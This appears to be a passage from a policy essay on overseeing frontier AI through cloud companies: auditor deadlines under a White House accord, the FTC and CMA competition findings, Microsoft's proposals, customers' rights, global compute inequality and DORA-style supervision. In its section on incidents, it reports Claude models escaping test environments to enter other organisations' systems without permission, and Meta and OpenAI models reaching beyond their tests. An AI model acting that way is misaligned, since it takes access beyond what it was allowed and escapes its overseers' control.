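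The original text had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google and the others have until December 31, 2026 to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. They must have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they will also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

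For Google, the auditor is the most important of these, because Google's own framework lets the company decide when to involve outsiders, whereas the accord calls for an outsider every time. But Google will choose the auditor, presumably pay for the work, and write the minimum standards. The audit also has no deadline. SOC 2 audits have the same conflict of interest, but their auditors work from criteria that the accounting profession wrote.

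The accord has no penalties, and Trump told reporters it was morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

Mascellino describes the accord as addressed to companies that train and deploy frontier models. Google trains Gemini and also runs Claude for its customers, so it is unclear whether Google's auditor should examine both. The answer may matter little for Claude, because Anthropic also signed and must hire its own auditor. But Claude's weights are also on Amazon's machines, and Amazon did not promise to give auditors access. Anthropic's auditor may have to rely on Amazon's existing audit reports, unless Anthropic negotiated a right of inspection in its contract. The accord does not cover Amazon's Nova models or Microsoft's own models.

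### Adoption and incidents

Companies' adoption of these standards is well documented. Twelve had published frontier frameworks by the end of 2025, six signed the accord, and Microsoft has a catalogue of certificates. But there is very little evidence that these measures have reduced the number of incidents.

Some of the same companies had serious incidents in 2026. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed that models had reached beyond their tests. All three companies already had frontier frameworks.

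These incidents don't prove that the frameworks are useless. The companies were running far more capable agents than a year earlier, and better monitoring may have helped them find and report incidents they would once have missed. To judge a framework's effect, we would need to know how many incidents there would have been without it.

Microsoft and Google could test whether multi-factor login worked by counting break-ins across millions of accounts. Thefts of frontier models are far too rare to test a security standard this way. Suppose thieves would steal one model every two years without a standard, and a good standard halves that rate. Over four years, we would expect one theft instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

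Simulated attacks would show much sooner whether a standard works. Microsoft already promises to hire outside testers, where appropriate, to try to steal the weights of its high-risk models. Cloud companies could publish how often such attempts succeed before and after they adopt a new standard, so that customers could see any difference. SemiAnalysis could also compare the neoclouds it tests by the certificates they hold. If certified neoclouds were as easy to break into as uncertified ones, customers would have good reason to stop asking for the certificates.

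## Whether cloud companies should hold this power

The sixth premise of the argument for overseeing AI through cloud companies is that these companies will use their power well. Critics doubt this for four reasons. The companies profit from the developers they would oversee. Safety duties might protect the largest providers from competition. Private firms would decide questions that belong to the public. Most countries would have no say, because the computers and the companies that own them are in other countries.

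### Overseeing a partner and rival

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (FTC, 2025) reports what FTC staff learned from documents supplied up to September 2024. The staff did not judge whether anyone had broken the law. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson and a second commissioner supported only part of the report.

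The documents show what cloud companies asked for when they had leverage over a developer. One wanted the developer's new models at the same time as anyone else, with the same features and prices and equal marketing effort. In at least one partnership, the developer effectively couldn't release a new model itself before putting it on its partner's cloud. At least one cloud company also received advance notice of important decisions. These are mostly commercial demands, but the staff were studying competition, so their report is poor evidence of whether anyone also asked for better security.

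Cloud companies also learned a lot about their partners. One saw a developer's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. One planned to train its own models on its partner's output, and one described its partnerships as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive.

Safety oversight would add to this flow of information. To check on a developer, a cloud company might need to know what each large job was for and how a new model had done in tests, details that a rival would like to know. The company could keep these details from its own model-building staff or pass them straight to a regulator, but the developer would have to trust it to do so.

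Defenders can reply that a cloud company has its own reasons to want safe customers. A disaster at Anthropic would hurt Amazon's investment and reputation. Amazon also reported the problem with Claude Fable 5 to the government even though it owned a large stake in Anthropic and sold the model. Banks profit from their customers too, and governments still require them to look for money launderers.

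But an owner's interest in safety is much smaller than the public's. Suppose a month of extra testing would cost a developer $1 billion in sales and prevent an accident that has a 1% chance of happening. The accident would do $300 billion of damage, and the developer would have to pay $20 billion of that.

- For society, the testing costs $1 billion and prevents an expected loss of $3 billion.
- For a cloud company that owns 14% of the developer, it costs $140 million and prevents an expected loss of $28 million.

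The cloud company would therefore prefer to skip the testing, which would also cost it fees by delaying the model. Its interests are closer to the public's when the developer would suffer most of the damage, as with stolen weights.

A cloud provider may be freer to act than its revenue from a developer suggests. In one of the FTC's documents, a cloud company wrote that if its partner ran out of money, it could rent the machines to others or use them itself. This is more plausible when chips are scarce. But the financial ties have grown since the study. When the FTC published its report, the three cloud companies had invested about $24 billion in the two developers. In 2026, Amazon agreed to invest more than twice that amount in OpenAI alone.

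### Safety duties and market power

Overseeing AI through the cloud is easier when a few companies own most of the machines, but competition authorities generally want customers to have more choice.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in its *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) that competition in cloud services was not working well. In Britain and the European Economic Area, Microsoft and AWS each had 30–40% of the market for basic computing, storage and networking in 2024, while Google had 5–10%. Microsoft and AWS had earned returns substantially above their cost of capital for years. Fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year, partly because providers charge "egress fees" for moving data out and because each cloud works differently. The CMA calculated that if prices were 5% too high, British customers would be overpaying by about £500 million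 a year.

These findings have little bearing on Anthropic or OpenAI, which already use several clouds. The CMA found that AI had not yet had much effect on competition in cloud services, and that only a small number of customers, mainly AI developers, were renting AI chips. The findings are more relevant to a hospital that already keeps its records on Azure. The hospital probably didn't choose Azure for Azure's AI models, but it may find them easiest to buy there, and would then get Microsoft's filters and monitoring.

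The inquiry recommended that the CMA's board consider investigating Microsoft and AWS for "strategic market status", a designation that would let the CMA impose binding requirements on their cloud businesses. In March 2026 the board decided to accept voluntary steps for now, listed in the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). Both companies will drop egress fees for British customers who are switching providers, lower them for customers who use several clouds, and connect their data centres directly to each other and to Google's. Tech Policy Press notes that these commitments are not binding.

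The CMA opened a formal investigation into Microsoft's business software, including Windows and its office programs. The earlier inquiry had found that Microsoft's licensing terms put AWS and Google at a disadvantage when customers wanted to run Microsoft software on their clouds. In October, the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) set out a plan to designate Microsoft for this software. EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) reports that cloud licensing is among the subjects the CMA may take up next.

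Safety duties could make the market more concentrated, because some of their costs don't depend on a company's size. Suppose compliance costs every provider $5 million a year. That is about 0.003% of AWS's cloud infrastructure revenue, but 5% of revenue for a neocloud that takes in $100 million. If such costs drove out neoclouds, start-ups would have fewer places to rent chips. In 2023, one of the cloud companies in the FTC's study was already turning away start-ups that needed many chips for a short time and couldn't sign long contracts.

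This is a good argument against applying every duty to every provider, but a weaker one against having duties at all. A regulator can set a threshold that exempts a small company renting out a few hundred chips from the most expensive requirements. It can also impose some duties only on the largest firms, as British competition law does with strategic market status. And some small providers should have to improve or close. At one neocloud, SemiAnalysis was able to run code in another customer's account, and better security mattered more to the customers there than having another supplier to choose from.

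### Are Microsoft's proposals self-serving?

Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft spent years fueling the AI fire*, writes that the safety proposals Microsoft sent to Congress in December 2026 look like "pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals".

The proposals contain some protection against this. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Laws Must Pass by 2027, Microsoft Urges* that they would exempt smaller models and open-weight models. Microsoft wants mandatory government tests before release only for models at the "true frontier", which few small companies could afford to train. Identity checks on customers who rent computing power at frontier scale would also cost smaller cloud companies little.

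The exemption for open-weight models protects small developers at some cost to safety, since the best of these models are close to the frontier.

Smaller rivals have more reason to worry about who writes the details of the rules. Microsoft wants governments to keep authority over the requirements, but to build on standards and practices already emerging in industry and involve industry experts from the start. This would save time and give governments expertise they need. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft helped write many of those standards, so the resulting rules may suit their data centres and compliance departments better than a newcomer's. In a related complaint about public contracts, some smaller cloud providers told the CMA's inquiry that the largest had unfair access to politicians and senior civil servants, according to Tech Policy Press.

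Endicott also accuses Microsoft of not following the rules it wants Congress to adopt. Microsoft's own policies give this charge some support. Its proposals call for qualified outsiders to assess advanced models, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows, but its Frontier Governance Framework lets internal experts decide when to involve outsiders. Microsoft also didn't sign the White House accord, which calls for an outside auditor or evaluator. The company argues that safety can't be left to developers alone, but its framework leaves out most of the models it hosts for other developers.

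Microsoft can fairly answer that it is asking for a law because voluntary action isn't enough. It can't make government testing compulsory by itself, and if it alone delayed its models, customers could buy someone else's. But that doesn't explain why Microsoft hasn't promised to have outsiders assess every high-risk model, which it could do without Congress's permission and at little cost compared with delaying a release.

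### Who decides about contested uses

Few people think a cloud company oversteps when it requires customers to use multi-factor login. People disagree much more about whether an army should use AI to choose targets, or whether a government may search its citizens' phone calls. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft all refused to host a lawful but controversial use, they could come close to banning it without any parliament voting on it.

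Microsoft's leaders seem to share some of this concern. Giella quotes Brad Smith describing the technology industry as "a system that no one within it controls or feels fully accountable to address". In its proposals, Microsoft says that some abilities could become "too consequential to remain subject to unilateral private decision-making".

A customer who loses service also has fewer rights than someone punished by a court. Microsoft normally lets a customer explain or fix a problem before suspending access to a model service, but Microsoft also writes the rule, investigates the breach and hears the explanation. A customer can sue its provider, as Parler did, but a court will mostly ask whether the provider kept to its contract.

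European law gives a social media user more protection than a cloud customer. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a large social media platform and a cloud company must both give reasons when they suspend someone over forbidden content. The platform must also hear the user's complaint free of charge and engage with an independent dispute body if the user goes to one. The cloud company has neither of these duties, because they apply only to platforms that spread content to the public. If a cloud company cut off a developer's access to chips because the developer had skipped a safety test, the Act probably wouldn't help the developer at all, since the dispute would not be about content.

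Cloud companies could give customers similar rights in their contracts. A developer accused of breaking a safety condition might get written reasons, two weeks to reply and a decision from an arbitrator both sides had accepted in advance. In an emergency, the company could act first and hold the hearing afterwards.

Transparency reports would help outsiders judge whether a company was using its power fairly. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already regularly publish counts of government demands for customer data. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many users appeal and how many appeals succeed. If a cloud company published the same figures for its model service and most appeals succeeded, customers would know it was suspending people too readily.

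Because there are so few frontier developers, counts of restrictions on them are much less useful. Readers learn almost nothing from a report that a provider restricted one developer last year unless it also gives the reason. Microsoft was more informative when it stopped some services to the Israeli defence ministry, because it explained what its review had examined and found.

Defenders of private decisions point out that a company also has a right to choose its customers, and that a customer refused by one provider can still turn to others. This argument is convincing for a small customer with many alternatives, but less so for a frontier developer, and it fails if all the large clouds adopt the same rule. Norms are effective when providers share them, so the norms that would do most for safety also most need public approval.

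Governments do not always offer better protection either. Anthropic had almost no time to contest the Commerce Department's order against Fable and Mythos. Government rules, like those of cloud companies, should come with reasons, a deadline for replying and review by a judge.

### Countries without advanced AI chips

*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, provides the most detailed map of where cloud companies keep their AI chips. The researchers used company websites and customer interfaces to list every cloud region, or group of connected data centres near a particular city, that AWS, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent offered in October 2023. They then recorded which of five Nvidia chips a customer could rent in each region, and interviewed ten experts to help explain the pattern.

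They found 187 regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong separately from mainland China. Only 101 of the regions, in 30 countries, had any of the chips.

| Group | Countries | AI chips in their cloud regions |
|---|---|---|
| China and the United States | 2 | 27 and 22 regions with AI chips, nearly half the total |
| The rest of the "Compute North" | 15 | At least one region with the A100 or H100, suitable for developing advanced models |
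| "Compute South" | 13 | Only the older V100, more useful for running models than for training them |
| "Compute Desert" | All others | None |

China had more regions with AI chips than the United States, but the American ones had better chips. Eight of the nine regions that offered the H100, then the most powerful of the five chips, were in the United States, and the other was in the Netherlands. The Compute Desert included every country that the International Monetary Fund classes as low-income or lower-middle-income, except India.

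The census counts regions, so a region with a hundred H100s counts the same as one with 50,000. The cloud companies keep their chip numbers secret, and none of the experts would or could reveal them. The census also leaves out Google's own chips, neoclouds and private clusters such as Meta's.

The census is also three years old. It found one cloud region in Norway, with none of the five chips, but by 2026 ByteDance alone was using more than 2,000 newer Nvidia chips there. The details have changed, but the general inequality has probably lasted, because the experts' reasons for it still apply. Large clusters are cheaper to run in one place than in many, and developers can send training jobs abroad without losing much speed.

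Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that a country in the Compute North could use its territory to influence AI, for example by requiring an audit of a developer's data and algorithms before training begins. Most of the group's 15 smaller members would have little leverage this way, because the developer could train the model in another country. A country has more influence over running a trained model if the model must respond quickly, because the machines then need to be fairly close to the users.

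A cloud provider's nationality matters as well as the location of its data centres, because American companies have to obey American law wherever their machines are. The US government's order against Claude Fable 5 cut off customers all over the world, whose governments had no part in the decision. A safety norm set by American cloud companies would reach customers abroad in much the same way.

People in poorer countries can benefit when cloud companies set security norms. When AWS blocked public access to new storage areas by default, a clinic in Kenya got the same protection as a bank in New York, and Kenya's government didn't have to write a rule or hire an inspector. Nearly everyone wants ordinary security norms, so they work well across countries, unlike norms about speech, surveillance or military use, which governments and citizens disagree about.

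Countries can try to become less dependent by building their own computers, but building enough of them is hard. LUMI, a European public supercomputer in Finland, has 11,912 AI chips made by AMD. Even if each chip were as fast as an H100, LUMI would have only about a hundredth of the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. A cheaper step is for governments to find out what computing capacity their countries already have. Lehdonvirta and colleagues report that Norway requires data centre operators to register with the government and provide basic details of their capabilities and workloads.

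### Public rules, supervision and audits

Governments could let cloud companies keep their role in AI safety while limiting their freedom to misuse it. Three remedies deal with different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Public rules that providers carry out | Providers no longer decide which uses to forbid or which customers to favour | Providers may avoid looking for breaches; other countries have no vote |
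| Direct supervision of cloud companies | Officials can check whether providers do their job | Officials need expertise and a way to put pressure on foreign firms |
| Independent audits | Customers and governments get evidence from outside the company | Someone still has to write the standard and choose the auditor |

Under public rules, a legislature or regulator would decide which customers to check, which workloads to report and when to stop service. Sastry and colleagues prefer this arrangement. Amazon would have to treat Anthropic like any other developer, and a developer that disagreed with a rule could challenge it in court or campaign to change it. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips works roughly like this.

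Public rules don't remove the profit motive, so providers might do as little as they could get away with, as American banks did before regulators enforced the Bank Secrecy Act. A bad rule also does more damage than one company's bad policy, because it binds every provider. And an American rule wouldn't give Kenya or Brazil a say.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is an example of direct supervision. It has applied since January 2025 and is meant to keep banks, insurers and other financial firms running when their technology fails. Because so many of these firms rent from the same few cloud companies, the Act lets European financial authorities supervise the most important suppliers directly. The authorities choose these suppliers based on how much damage a failure would do, how many important financial firms rely on them and how hard they would be to replace.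 In November 2025, the authorities named 19 critical providers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

Supervision under DORA works as follows:

1. One of three European authorities becomes the provider's lead overseer.
2. The overseer can demand documents, question staff and inspect sites.
3. It sends the provider recommendations, for example on security or on the use of subcontractors.
4. The provider has 60 days to say whether it will follow them or explain why not.
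5. If the risk remains, national regulators can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using the service.

The overseer can fine a provider that obstructs it up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for up to six months. For a provider with a turnover of €100 billion a year, that is about €2.7 million a day, or roughly €500 million over six months. But the overseer can't fine a provider for rejecting a recommendation. A provider's main reason to accept one is that it could otherwise lose banks as customers.

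DORA also suggests a partial answer to the problem of geography. The EU had only 11 of the 101 regions with AI chips in the Oxford census, but it can supervise American cloud companies because they want to sell to European banks. Having many cloud customers may therefore give a government more influence than having many data centres. Small countries with few customers would struggle to gain this influence alone, but they could gain some of it by acting together.

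DORA doesn't deal with AI safety as such. Its overseers check whether a bank could keep working if Azure went down, but they have no mandate to assess whether a model on Azure could help someone make a poison. The Act also exempts suppliers that serve only their own corporate group. A similar law for AI would have to drop this exemption, or it would miss the data centres that Meta and Google use for their own models. Its supervisors would also need to understand frontier AI.

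Independent audits need fewer officials. An auditor could check whether a cloud company applies the same security requirements to its own models as to Anthropic's, whether the staff who build its models can see a rival's confidential data, and how often it suspends customers by mistake. These are factual questions, and an auditor with access to the company's records could answer most of them.

The auditor couldn't settle whether the company should host a military surveillance system, because that is a political question. A regulator could choose the auditor and charge the company for the work, to avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a company hires its own auditor.

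Audits could also help countries that can't afford a large regulator. Microsoft proposes that governments agree on common standards of evidence and qualifications for evaluators, so that one country can accept an assessment made in another. Kenya could then accept a report on AWS without sending its own inspectors to Virginia, but it would need a seat on the body that writes the standard to influence what evaluators look for.
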